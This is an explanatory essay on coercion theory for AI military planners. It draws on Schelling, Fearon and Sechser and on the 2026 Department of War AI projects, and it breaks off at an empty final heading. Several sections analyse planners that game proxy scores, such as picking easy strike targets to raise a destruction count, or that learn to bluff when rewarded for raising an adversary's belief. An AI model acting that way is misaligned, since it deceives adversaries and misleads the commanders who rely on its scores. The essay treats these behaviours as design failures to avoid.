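# Coercion as an objective for AI military planners

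## What coercion is, and what an AI planner would be asked to do

Coercion is the use of threats or limited force to make an adversary choose what the coercer wants. Governments use it in peace and in war, for example to keep a neighbour from invading or to make an invader withdraw. The modern theory goes back largely to the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *Arms and Influence* appeared in 1966, when nuclear weapons dominated strategic debate. Schelling started from the premise that a coerced government still makes a decision. It can refuse, as weak governments have refused strong ones.

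An AI planner is a system that proposes or chooses courses of military action by scoring them against an objective, which is a written or numerical statement of what the plan should achieve. The planner can score a plan to capture a bridge by checking who holds the bridge at the end of a simulation. It cannot check a plan to coerce a government into bringing its army home this way, because the result depends on what the government decides, and a simulation contains only its designers' guess about that decision.

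### Brute force and the power to hurt

Schelling (1966), in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book, distinguished between two uses of military force. Brute force takes, holds or destroys something directly. Force can also hurt people, who will do a good deal to avoid being hurt. His example of brute force is the hunting down and extermination of Comanches in the American West, which required no decision from the victims. His example of the power to hurt is Mexico City in 1847, where the United States traded the captured capital for everything it wanted from the war. The Americans did not have to spell out what they could do to the city, because the Mexican government had already seen them shell Vera Cruz, where General Scott refused a truce that would have let women and children leave.

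The same act can be coercion or brute force. Schelling counts raids on Comanche villages to make the survivors behave as coercion, though brute force might have caused much the same deaths. He read the battle of Verdun both ways. The Germans were using brute force if they wanted to remove French infantry as an obstacle, and coercion if they wanted the loss of sons and husbands to become so unbearable that France would welcome surrender. The casualty figure fits both descriptions, so a planner with only that figure could not tell which kind of campaign it was running.

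A count can even change its sign. Schelling pointed out that if jail exists to keep criminals off the streets, it succeeds by holding many of them, whereas if it exists as a threat, it succeeds when few people have to go there. Air campaigns have the same ambiguity. Under brute force, more destruction generally means more progress. A coercer who has to keep destroying things has a target that has not yet given in. (The "target" here is the government or group under pressure; a place or object that a weapon is to hit is a "strike target".)

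Coercion also depends on whose mind has to change. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 were pure violence against Londoners, meant to frighten them. Schelling noted that to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency, because frightened people came late to work, and that a few casualties were not going to coerce him. Anyone giving an AI planner the objective "reduce the enemy's will" would need to specify whether that meant the public's will or the cabinet's.

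### What the target has to believe

Coercion includes deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make an adversary do, stop or undo something, often with some force already applied. *Coercion Theory*, Biddle's introduction for military practitioners, explains that a deterrer punishes if the adversary acts, while a compeller usually punishes until the adversary acts. It also reports Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, in which compellence succeeded only about 35 percent of the time. Powerful states often use compellence despite this low success rate, which is a reason to be suspicious of any planner that predicts much better results.

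Biddle found that American joint doctrine had for years used the language of coercion theory loosely or wrongly, and that one unpublished draft used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. A staff officer might catch the error from context, but an AI planner that took its objective from such a text would plan for brute force instead of coercion.

A signal is a statement or act that tells the target what the coercer will do. Credibility is the target's belief that the coercer will carry out a threat or promise. Resolve is how much loss and risk a side will bear before it gives way. Assurance is the promise that if the target complies, the pain will stop and no new demand will follow. People tend to forget assurance, but Schelling gave it equal standing with the threat because the pain has to appear to depend on what the target does.

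One can put the logic in a single line. Suppose the coercer demands something that the target values at V. If the target refuses, it keeps the thing with probability s, the chance that its own military effort succeeds, and it expects harm H with probability p. If it complies, it gives the thing up and still expects harm H with probability q. A target that weighed these coolly would comply when

s × V < (p − q) × H

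The credibility of the threat is p, and good assurance keeps q low. The left side is a rough measure of resolve, the amount of harm (discounted for doubt) that the target will bear before it yields. When p and q both equal one, the right side is zero however large H is, and the threat fails because a government that expects destruction whatever it does has no reason to comply.

This model is crude. It leaves out quarrels within cabinets and leaders who fear their own colleagues more than foreign bombers. Biddle, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, also stressed that two sides can see the same situation quite differently. But the model does show why coercion is difficult. Every quantity in it is the target's own estimate or valuation. The coercer's aircraft can damage bridges and fuel depots, but the target may not revise its estimates in response.

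It also separates the two main methods of coercion. Punishment means hurting what the target values, or threatening to, which raises H. Denial means convincing the target that its military plan will fail, which lowers s. Robert Pape built his study of bombing campaigns, *Bombing to Win* (1996), on this division, and argued that when conventional bombing coerces, it does so through denial. Denial is easy to confuse with brute force because both hit armies and supply lines, but only denial needs the target to give up. Cutting a brigade's supplies so that its government will order it home is denial, while destroying the brigade outright is brute force.

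Material strength affects this comparison only through the target's beliefs about it. Biddle wrote that will and determination usually decide a coercive contest more than raw power does, and her example is Vietnam. The United States tried to coerce North Vietnam in the 1960s, but the North ended up coercing the United States by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept. American doctrine had recommended coercive pressure for "limited" goals. The goal may well have looked limited to Washington, but Hanoi had its own view of the stakes, and coercion could work only by changing that view.

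### How a planner ranks plans, and why a proxy fails

Military staffs already plan by comparing courses of action, which are alternative outlines of how to reach an aim. An AI planner automates the comparison. It generates candidates, perhaps by having a language model draft them or by varying the units, timings and strike targets in an existing plan. It runs each candidate through a simulation that predicts losses, damage, fuel use and other outcomes. Then it ranks the candidates by their score on the objective, and either gives the best few to a commander or uses them to start another round.

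A machine can compare thousands of options where a staff might compare a handful, which makes it attractive for planning but also dangerous when the aim is coercion. Nobody can observe a foreign cabinet's resolve in the middle of a campaign, so the objective will probably contain a proxy, something countable that stands in for the aim. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

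In an invented case, a coercer wants a neighbouring state to withdraw a brigade from a disputed valley. In past campaigns, governments that lost more targets to strikes gave way sooner, so the planner's designers score plans by the number of targets destroyed. The planner offers two plans. Plan A hits 400 lightly defended warehouses all over the country and never pauses, because pausing would lower its score. Plan B hits 60 bridges and depots that supply the brigade, then stops for five days while a mediator carries an offer. The neighbour values the valley at 50, in the same units used to measure harm from the strikes.

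| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Strike targets destroyed (the planner's score) | 400 | 60 |
| Harm the target expects if the bombing goes on (H) | 100 | 60 |
| Belief that refusal brings this harm (p) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Belief that the harm comes even after compliance (q) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance of holding the valley by force (s) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of refusing, s × V | 40 | 20 |
| Harm that compliance avoids, (p − q) × H | 20 | 36 |
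| Decision | refuses | withdraws |

The planner picks Plan A by a wide margin, and the neighbour does not concede. The historical record was sound, but it came from commanders who chose strike targets for military reasons, so a high count was a by-product of a serious campaign. The planner chooses targets to raise the count, so it picks the easiest ones, and a high count is no longer connected with concessions.

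Having the planner maximize the chance of compliance directly would be better than using this score, but it would move the problem into the adversary model, where it is harder to see. The adversary model is the planner's estimate of what the target values, believes and will do. It would supply p, q, s and V, and it is itself a proxy. If its errors vary from plan to plan, the plans at the top of a long ranking will include many whose effect it has overestimated. This overestimate tends to grow as the planner searches more candidates.

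### The American projects of 2026

The US government has begun to commission parts of such a system. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered seven "pace-setting projects". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Each project has a single leader and must give users a first demonstration within six months. The second, Agent Network, covers AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a strike target to attacking it and checking the result.) The third, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation. Two of the planner's functions, generating options and simulating them, therefore each have a project.

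The department launched Agent Network on 25 June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, was narrower than the January description and omitted campaign planning, although MeriTalk listed operational planning among the tasks the agents would support. The announcement promised agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, and it stated that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. Options within seconds help against a missile launcher that is about to move, but their value is less obvious to a coercer who is waiting for a foreign government to meet, argue and reply.

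Thunderforge comes closer to a campaign planner. Tadross and Jonker (2026) described it in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, written for Scale AI, the company developing it. They said that staffs need two years to produce an operational plan, which is often out of date before it reaches print. In their design, agents would run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions and validate courses of action, and commanders would get a probability-weighted analysis. They wrote in the future tense, about what agents "will be designed to" do, and offered no measurements. The claim that Thunderforge cuts planning time by 36 percent is vendor-reported. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, an unnamed Pentagon official made a larger claim for generative AI in general, saying that an Army corps had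 written its operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. Even if both figures are right, they measure how fast a staff produces a plan and not the plan's quality.

The term "physics-based" in the Scale AI account is revealing, because physics can determine whether a bomb of a given weight will collapse a given bridge span, but not whether a cabinet will then vote to withdraw. The probability of that vote must come from another source. Tadross and Jonker also compared their system's advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. The comparison fits brute force better than coercion. In chess one side's gain is the other's loss, but Schelling held that coercion is possible only where the two sides' interests are not absolutely opposed, so that some bargain leaves the target better off giving in.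 A coercer also wants the target to have time to respond.

Only the fifth project, Project Grant, bears directly on coercion. The Department of War memorandum publicly describes it only as "transformation of deterrence from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, uses the same words and lists the project under intelligence, apart from the warfighting projects.

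The sentence allows a modest reading and an ambitious one. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) took the modest one, that the project would make posture planning more "dynamic", which might mean little more than moving ships and aircraft less predictably. On the ambitious reading, software would adjust the pressure on an adversary as the adversary reacts, and analysts would be able to read the reactions as effects of the pressure. Pressure that continues until somebody responds is closer to compellence than to deterrence, whatever the project's label. "Interpretable results" is also ambiguous. It could mean software output that a commander can follow, which is a hard but familiar engineering problem, or adversary behaviour that reveals the adversary's reasons, for which no one has a general method.

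The only further official description seems to be *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave to a House subcommittee in May. He said that Project Grant and a sister project break down barriers between Title 10 data, held under the laws that govern military operations, and Title 50 data, held under those that govern intelligence. He named US Indo-Pacific Command as a co-lead, which suggests China is the main concern, though he did not say so. He kept the phrase "dynamic pressure" but left out "interpretable results". The omission may mean little, since the statement covered seven projects in a few lines. Neither document gives a funding figure for Project Grant or identifies the adversaries, the forms of pressure, or the software's role in choosing between them.

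Outsiders may find it harder to learn more. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that Stanley's office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and that its redesigned website no longer gave basic details of its priorities and structure and now listed only two officials. Stanley said existing programmes would continue without interruption.

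The Department of War has, however, published how it means to judge the projects. It told Stanley's office to track how fast each one deploys and to set measures of usage and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Usage and strikes are easy to count, and Stanley credited his office's systems with helping US forces to hit upwards of 13,000 strike targets in the war with Iran. A deterrence project has mission impact when a government considers an attack and then decides against it, which leaves nothing to count. A team that must show progress every month will be tempted to report the things it can count, and a planner built by that team could easily end up with them as its objective. A better measure might avoid this, or the problem might be the aim itself, since it is unclear whether a planner can pursue an aim whose success is a change in someone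 else's mind.

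## Stating the demand, and why compellence is harder to specify than deterrence

A demand succeeds when the harm that compliance spares the target is greater than the value of what it gives up. With v written for s × V, the target complies when

(p − q) × H > v

As before, p and q are its beliefs that punishment will follow refusal and compliance respectively, and H is the harm.

This example uses the neighbour with the brigade in the disputed valley and sets v to 40. The first row of the table gives the neighbour's beliefs at the start of the campaign, and each other row changes something the coercer might try to influence.

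| | p | q | H | Harm that compliance avoids | v | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 40 | resists |
| More damage | 0.8 | 0.5 | 120 | 36 | 40 | resists |
| Better assurance | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 40 | complies |
| More damage, worse assurance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 120 | 24 | 40 | resists |

Persuading the neighbour that it will probably be safe after it withdraws is enough to get the brigade moved without extra bombing, while increasing the damage by a fifth is not.

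A coercer whom the target already trusts, though, gains more by threatening extra damage than by offering further assurance. Raising H by a tenth adds a tenth of (p − q) × H to the harm that compliance avoids, while cutting q by a tenth adds a tenth of q × H. Cutting q therefore adds more whenever q is greater than half of p. This is true at the starting values (q = 0.5, p = 0.8), but once q has fallen to 0.3, raising H adds more.

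The last row is there because changing one term can change another. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe Max Abrahms's argument that the extreme acts that make a terrorist group's threats believable also make people doubt its promises of restraint. If heavier bombing has this effect on the neighbour, it leaves the coercer worse off than at the start. An AI planner that treated q as a constant would never detect this effect and would keep recommending more damage.

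Iraq came close to the case where p and q are equal. In the 1990s its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq could go from implementing 20 percent of their demands to implementing 70 percent and still have no guarantee against another attack. Robert Jervis similarly argued in 2003 that the Bush administration weakened its own threats by refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons.

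### The same inequality for deterrence

Now suppose the brigade has not yet entered the valley and the coercer wants to keep it out. The rule stays the same, but v is now what the neighbour would gain by seizing the valley, discounted for the chance that the seizure fails. p is the neighbour's belief that entering will bring strikes, and q is its belief that strikes will come even if the brigade stays at home.

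The values one should expect differ between deterrence and compellence. A deterrer who has not attacked anyone is already doing what it promises, and Cebul and colleagues note Schelling's observation that this inaction supports the assurance in advance. With q at 0.1 and the other numbers as at the start, staying home spares the neighbour 70, well above the 40 it could gain. A compeller in the middle of a bombing campaign, by contrast, has to promise to stop an attack that is visibly under way.

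The value v probably differs as well, because people tend to fight harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. The same valley may be worth more to a government that holds it than to one that wants it. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists this asymmetry among the reasons scholars have given for thinking compellence is harder than deterrence.

### What the coercer has to settle

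Schelling separated deterrence from compellence on practical grounds. A deterrer draws a line and waits for the adversary to move, while a compeller has to act first. Schelling thought this made compellent threats less believable, because the coercer keeps the last clear chance to avoid a fight and the target may expect it to take that chance. In a planning system, a deterrent plan can be a conditional order that nobody executes, but a compellent plan needs an opening action and a date for it.

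In Schelling's view, a compellent demand also needs a deadline. Without one, a government told to leave a valley can always intend to leave next month, whereas a warning not to cross a river can stand for decades. Sechser found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their freedom of action, and he left deadlines out of his definition so that their value could be tested.

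Compellence also makes it harder to specify how much compliance is enough. "Do not enter" permits no entry at all, but "withdraw" leaves open whether the engineers may stay to clear mines, how far back the brigade must go and whether it may return in the spring. The size of the demand also affects whether it succeeds. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes a coercer that wants the largest possible concession but also wants to avoid war, which larger demands make more likely. If a planner earns points for compliance and may also choose the demand, it can raise its score by asking for less, down to something the neighbour was happy to give anyway. People therefore have to either fix the demand before the planner starts or include the value of the concession in the score.

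Compliance with a compellent threat is also more visible than compliance with a deterrent one. A government that pulls a brigade out of the valley does so in front of its own public and officers, while one that decides against entering can say it never meant to. The political scientist Robert Art argued that compellence engages the target's passions more directly because of the pain and humiliation it inflicts. In the inequality, humiliation is part of v, and a coercer can sometimes reduce it with little effort, for example by letting the withdrawal look like a routine troop rotation.

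Finally, a compeller has to decide when to stop the pressure. It could stop when the neighbour announces the withdrawal, when the first trucks leave or when the last ones cross the river. Stopping at the announcement gives up the leverage before the withdrawal has begun. Waiting for the last truck means bombing a government that is complying, which raises q at the worst moment. Even a well-timed halt doesn't rule out further demands. Schelling wrote that the compeller also has to promise "I won't try again for the second mile", which he thought was hard to demonstrate in advance except through a long record of kept promises.

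### Both objectives in plain language

An objective for deterring the neighbour might read:

*No unit of the neighbour's army enters the valley while our warning stands, because its government expects to lose more by entering than by staying out.*

An objective for compelling it might read:

*By noon on 30 June the neighbour's government orders its brigade out of the valley and behind the river, because it expects strikes to continue if the brigade stays and to end if it leaves.*

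| Term | Deterrence | Compellence | Can the coercer observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | No unit enters | The brigade leaves and stays out | Yes, with good surveillance |
| Time limit | None while the warning stands | Noon on 30 June | Yes |
| Sufficient compliance | Any entry is a breach | All guns and vehicles gone; 50 medics may remain for a week | Yes, once someone has defined it |
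| End of pressure | Nothing to stop | Strikes pause when the column moves and end when it crosses the river | Yes, the coercer controls it |
| p | Belief that entering brings strikes | Belief that staying brings strikes | No |
| q | Belief that strikes come anyway | Belief that strikes or new demands follow withdrawal | No |
| H | Harm it expects from strikes | Harm it expects from further strikes | In part: damage is visible, its importance to the government is not |
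| v | Gain from taking the valley | Loss of the valley, plus the cost of a public retreat | No |
| Cause | It stays out because of the threat | It leaves because of the threat | Hardly ever for deterrence, sometimes for compellence |

In each sentence, the part before "because" is observable, but the part after it mostly isn't. The compellence objective takes more work to write, because three of its observable terms need decisions that a deterrer can skip. But it is easier to score, because a withdrawal is an event with a date. The deterrence objective is quick to write, but a planner pursuing it would receive a full score even on days when the neighbour had no intention of moving.

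The coding rules in Sechser's dataset suggest one way to score compellence accurately. He recorded compliance (the target gave in) separately from compulsion (the challenger got what it wanted by force), each as full, partial or none. Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the coalition then drove his army out, so the United States achieved its aim without compliance. Sechser also gave no credit when the outcome had another cause. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but by then the threat of force had dissipated, so he counted neither compliance nor compulsion. A planner that recorded only whether the demanded result occurred would score all these outcomes alike.

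### How often compellent threats have worked

Sechser built the dataset because scholars had studied deterrence far more than compellence. The standard collections of crises and disputes did not separate the two, and they included events such as airspace violations and border skirmishes in which nobody demanded anything. Sechser's dataset contains 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001. In each, a state explicitly demanded that another state materially change the status quo, and backed the demand with a threat of military force. He left out threats to rebel groups, threats without a clear demand, and cases where the challenger had already seized what it wanted and was only telling the owner to accept the loss.

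The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent. Partial compliance counts as failure here, so a coercer content with half of its demand would have succeeded more often. The 41.4 percent is slightly above the roughly 35 percent that Downes found across five studies. Threats that came with a mobilization or a show of force succeeded 50 percent of the time, and threats without one only 12.5 percent.

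Stronger challengers did not succeed more often. Challengers that outspent their targets on their armed forces succeeded in 36.2 percent of episodes, compared with 59.6 percent for those that spent less than their targets. Sechser offered these two-way comparisons as a first check, not as a substitute for models that control for other factors. *Standoffs*, an analysis of more than 200 compellent threats, also found that nuclear states were no more successful than others.

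For a campaign planner, the largest limitation is that he excluded threats between states already at war with each other. He suspected that these work differently because a country at war has already given up its last clear chance to avoid fighting. The 41.4 percent is therefore a base rate for demands made before a war, and a planner who used it to forecast the fifth week of a bombing campaign would be applying it to a situation the data exclude. The data are also old. *Contra Schelling* argues that agency has since spread among more states and that this has made coercion by a dominant power less effective. If so, the historical rate would be too high for a country like the United States.

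The American record looks worse than the general one. Cebul and colleagues report that Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, in a 2003 book, examined 15 prominent cases of US coercive diplomacy and found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. The sample is small, and prominent cases are a poor sample because a threat that works within a day seldom becomes a famous crisis. The cases are therefore better evidence that American coercion often fails than of its exact failure rate.

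### Why strong states fail

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) traced such failures to the target's fear of further demands. A weak state that gives in once looks likely to give in again, so it may resist a demand it could otherwise accept, or even fight a war it expects to lose, to discourage later demands. In his model, a challenger that recognized this fear could compensate for it by offering a side payment or demanding less. He argued that military strength makes the information needed to do this harder to get, so strong challengers often fail to do it.

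This fear adds to v in the inequality. Suppose the neighbour accepts the assurance in the third row of the table above, so that withdrawal spares it 50, but it expects to lose another 15 in later disputes if it backs down. It would then lose 55 by withdrawing and be spared only 50, so it stays in the valley. The threat of strikes and the promise to stop them are as credible as before, but the planner's estimate of v was too low because it covered only this valley and left out the later disputes.

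Cebul and colleagues accept that targets fear further demands but explain the resistance more simply. In their account, the target has concluded that the challenger will come back whatever it does (a high q), so it gains nothing by yielding and keeps what it has for as long as it can. It isn't trying to build a reputation for toughness. They expect a challenger's power to make its threats more believable and its assurances less so, and they think a strong state can escape this difficulty only by acquiring a reputation for restraint.

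A survey experiment on 1,028 Americans tested this in March 2018. Respondents acted as policy advisers in an imagined 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier island deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. A record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist and did not make China's threat less believable. Chinese superiority weakened the assurance, as predicted, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so a stronger China met less resistance overall.

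That last result is a problem for the claim that strength causes failure. The researchers respond that the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so more power could still raise p substantially. When the target already expects the strikes, more power can add little to p and may still raise q. The United States may often face such targets, but the experiment did not test that case. Its respondents were also ordinary citizens reading a short text, whereas in a real crisis a handful of officials decide, with more at stake and more time to think about the challenger's next move.

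*Strategies of Coercion are Effective* (Borghard, 2021) examines an assumption behind US policy and argues that American coercion often fails because Washington overlooks how much more the issue matters to the target. In this third explanation, v was high from the start, regardless of any fear about the future. All three explanations fit the same failures, so a planner trained only on outcomes could not tell them apart, yet they call for different remedies. If the target fears for its reputation, the coercer should ask for less or offer something in return. If the target doubts the assurance, the coercer needs a record of kept promises, which no campaign plan can produce in a month. If the target cares more about the issue, the best advice may be not to make the threat, which a planner can give only if its options include doing nothing.

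### How well the difference holds up

The usual evidence that deterrence works more often than compellence is a comparison of success rates. Sechser compared his 41.4 percent with the results of two studies of extended deterrence, threats meant to protect a third country. Paul Huth found that such threats worked about 59 percent of the time, and Vesna Danilovic, looking only at great powers, found 50 percent. Sechser called the conclusion tentative, and even that may be too strong. Even if his episodes were a random sample, a rate based on 210 of them would have a margin of error of almost seven points either way, and great powers threatened each other in only 20 of the 242 pairs of states in his data. The result also depends on what counts as a failed threat. An earlier study by Walter Petersen also found deterrence more successful, but he counted every interstate war as a failed compellent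 threat, including the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, which no demand preceded.

A deeper problem with the deterrence figures is that when no attack follows a threat, there may never have been a plan to attack. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein raised this objection in 1989 against the data of Huth and Bruce Russett, arguing that many of the threats in them responded to challenges that were ambiguous or did not exist. If nobody meant to attack in half the successes behind a rate of 59 percent, removing those cases would lower the rate to about 42 percent, level with Sechser's figure for compellence. Removing a quarter of the successes would lower it to 52 percent. The objection could therefore account for the whole measured gap, but it does not show that there is no real gap. It has less force against the compellence figures, since few states threaten war to get something the other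 side already intends to hand over, and Sechser knew of no such case in his data.

Selection effects distort both rates. Suppose 100 governments would like to attack a protected neighbour. A visible alliance deters 80 of them before anyone makes an explicit threat. The other 20 prepare to attack, the protector threatens them explicitly, and 10 back down. A researcher who counts only explicit threats will report that deterrence works half the time, though it worked in 90 of the 100 cases. The 20 were also the most determined to attack. James Fearon used this reasoning to reach a surprising conclusion, that alliances and other prior signs of a defender's interest should be associated with deterrence failure in the crises we observe.

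The compellent threats on record are also a selected sample. Governments may hold back where they expect a refusal, which would make the measured success rate too high. They may also get the easy concessions through ordinary diplomacy, which would make it too low. The weak challengers that succeeded so often in Sechser's data may have threatened only when they had unusually good prospects. Nobody knows the net effect, so the success rates can neither establish nor refute the claim that compellence is harder than deterrence. This selection is a particular problem for an AI planner because it would consider many threats that no government ever chose to make, and the historical rate does not apply to those.

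The two sides can disagree about whether a threat is deterrence or compellence. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state for most of the 1950s, presented his threats against China as deterrence. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) recalls that the Chinese called them nuclear blackmail, and suggests that Schelling's word "compellence" might as well have been a correction of Dulles. Lebow and Stein made the same point about Taiwan, where Americans thought they were protecting the status quo and Beijing thought the United States was forcing it to accept the division of its country. Sechser dealt with the problem by asking only whether the threat aimed to change the material situation. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* made the categories for outcomes less rigid by adding compromise between success and failure.

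A rule like Sechser's is good enough for sorting cases consistently, and it preserves a difference in drafting, because an order to leave must specify a date and a quantity and an order to stay out need not. But the rule doesn't show how the target sees the demand. If the neighbour regards the valley as its own land under temporary foreign control, obeying a warning to stay out means accepting a loss. A planner told only to "deter" would enter v as a gain forgone and leave out the humiliation, so it would predict restraint from a government that believed it was surrendering part of its country.

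## Making a threat believable

When the coercer tells the neighbour to take its brigade out of the disputed valley or face strikes, the neighbour has to judge whether the strikes would come, and that judgement is p. A bluffer will make the same threat as a coercer that means to strike, because both want the brigade gone and neither loses anything by making it. The neighbour therefore learns nothing from the threat alone. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk is useful when two sides want the same thing, such as to agree on the brigade's route home, but it cannot show which coercers would fight.

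A costly signal is a statement or act that a bluffer would find too expensive or too dangerous to copy. Suppose a coercer that is willing to fight values the brigade's departure at 60, one that is unwilling values it at 20, and moving an armoured division to the border costs 30. If the move would persuade the neighbour to leave, the first coercer gains 30 by making it and the second loses 10. Only the first will move the division, so the neighbour can infer from its arrival that the coercer is willing to fight. If the move cost 15, both would make it, and the neighbour would learn nothing. This is a problem for an AI planner that scores plans partly on cost, because it will search for the cheapest signal, which is also the easiest for a bluffer to afford.

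### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance, such as by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whether or not they fight. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies later, and only if the threat turns out to be empty. In Fearon's account, the leader's own public imposes this penalty, which political scientists call an audience cost.

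The Formosa resolution of 1955 is an example of a government trying to make it harder for itself to back down. Congress passed it alongside an agreement to help defend Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling read the two together as a ceremony aimed at China and the Soviet Union. He thought the ceremony added to the American obligation as well as announcing it, because the United States could no longer abandon the island without an intolerable loss of prestige.

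A sunk cost works by revealing how much the leader already cares, whereas tying hands can change what the leader will do. For example, a president who considers fighting over the valley 25 points worse than dropping the matter would drop it. But if she has promised on television to strike at noon on 30 June, and breaking the promise would carry a penalty of 40 points, she will prefer to fight. The speech does her no harm if the neighbour gives in, but if the neighbour refuses, she fights a war she would otherwise have avoided. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and tying hands carries the greater risk of war.

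Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a government pays for a mobilization whether or not it fights, and that mobilizing also makes fighting more attractive by improving its chance of winning. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible again. A planner should therefore treat troops at the border as evidence of resolve, but not as proof.

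Fearon's two mechanisms may not be the only ones. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added installment costs, which a government keeps incurring over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but can partly recover later. In his experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

### Giving up options

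Schelling also described a more drastic method, in which the coercer removes its own alternatives. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and an enemy who sees the bridge burning can no longer count on the army retreating. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland. They could hardly have evacuated under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

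The Western garrison in Berlin worked the same way. Its 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 with the allies, could not have stopped the Soviet army. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die". No American government could have ignored their deaths. The commitment was strongest where it was most exact, in the western sectors that the troops physically occupied. The commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, so when the Berlin Wall went up, the Western governments could decide that they did not have to use force against it.

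A government that claims it has no choice but to carry out a threat will be harder to believe if its planning software can quickly produce many alternatives. Schelling noticed that the Department of Defense had made something of a principle of having many options, and he replied that some options are an embarrassment. The department's Agent Network is now meant to give commanders options within seconds.

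A planner that re-ranks its plans every day cannot be relied on to follow through on threats. Once a neighbour has refused a demand, the threatened strikes may score worse than quietly dropping the demand, in which case the planner will recommend dropping it. Its designers could prevent this by penalising it for the credibility lost when a threat goes unfulfilled, or by taking the decision away from it.

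### A planner that learns to bluff

Most signals fall somewhere between cheap talk and proof, and Bayes' rule gives how much they should change the target's belief. Suppose the target thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the coercer is resolved. Resolved coercers send a particular signal 90 percent of the time, and bluffers send it 40 percent of the time. In 100 such crises, 27 of the 30 resolved coercers send the signal, and so do 28 of the 70 bluffers. Resolved coercers therefore send 27 of the 55 signals, so a target that sees one should raise its belief from 30 to 49 percent.

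If bluffers instead send the signal 90 percent of the time, the neighbour sees 90 signals in 100 crises. The same 27 come from resolved coercers, so the neighbour still puts the chance that the coercer is resolved at 30 percent.

To see how this affects the decision, assume resolved coercers always strike after a refusal and bluffers never do, so p equals this belief. Nobody has bombed the neighbour yet, so q is only 0.05. H is 100 and v is 40.

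| Share of bluffers who send the signal | p after the signal | p after silence | Harm that compliance avoids, after the signal | Decision after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.07 | 44 | complies |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 25 | resists |

Suppose the planner's designers reward it for raising the neighbour's belief that the government will fight. Sending the signal raises that belief from 30 to 49 percent, so the planner learns to send it in every crisis, whatever its government intends. This works while the neighbour assumes the old rate of bluffing. After enough empty threats, the neighbour learns to disregard the signal, even in a crisis where the government does mean to fight. The government then has to fight because it can no longer show its intent by signalling or any other means.

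In the first row of the table, the neighbour's belief is 49 percent in 55 crises and 7 percent in the other 45, which averages 30 percent, the same as its starting value. No signal changes the average if the target knows how often each kind of coercer sends it. A planner can raise the average only by keeping the target mistaken about those frequencies, so an objective that rewards a higher average belief rewards deception, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

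Rewarding compliance instead of belief helps only a little. With these numbers, the neighbour still withdraws as long as bluffers send the signal less than about 47 percent of the time, so moderate bluffing still raises the planner's reward. A planner that scores one crisis at a time has no reason to stop at a moderate level, because each further bluff appears to have no downside. The designers could penalize bluffing, but nobody knows how large the penalty should be. A simpler rule would let the planner propose threats only after people have decided that they would carry them out. The planner would then look for ways to communicate resolve that already exists.

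### Whether leaders pay for empty threats

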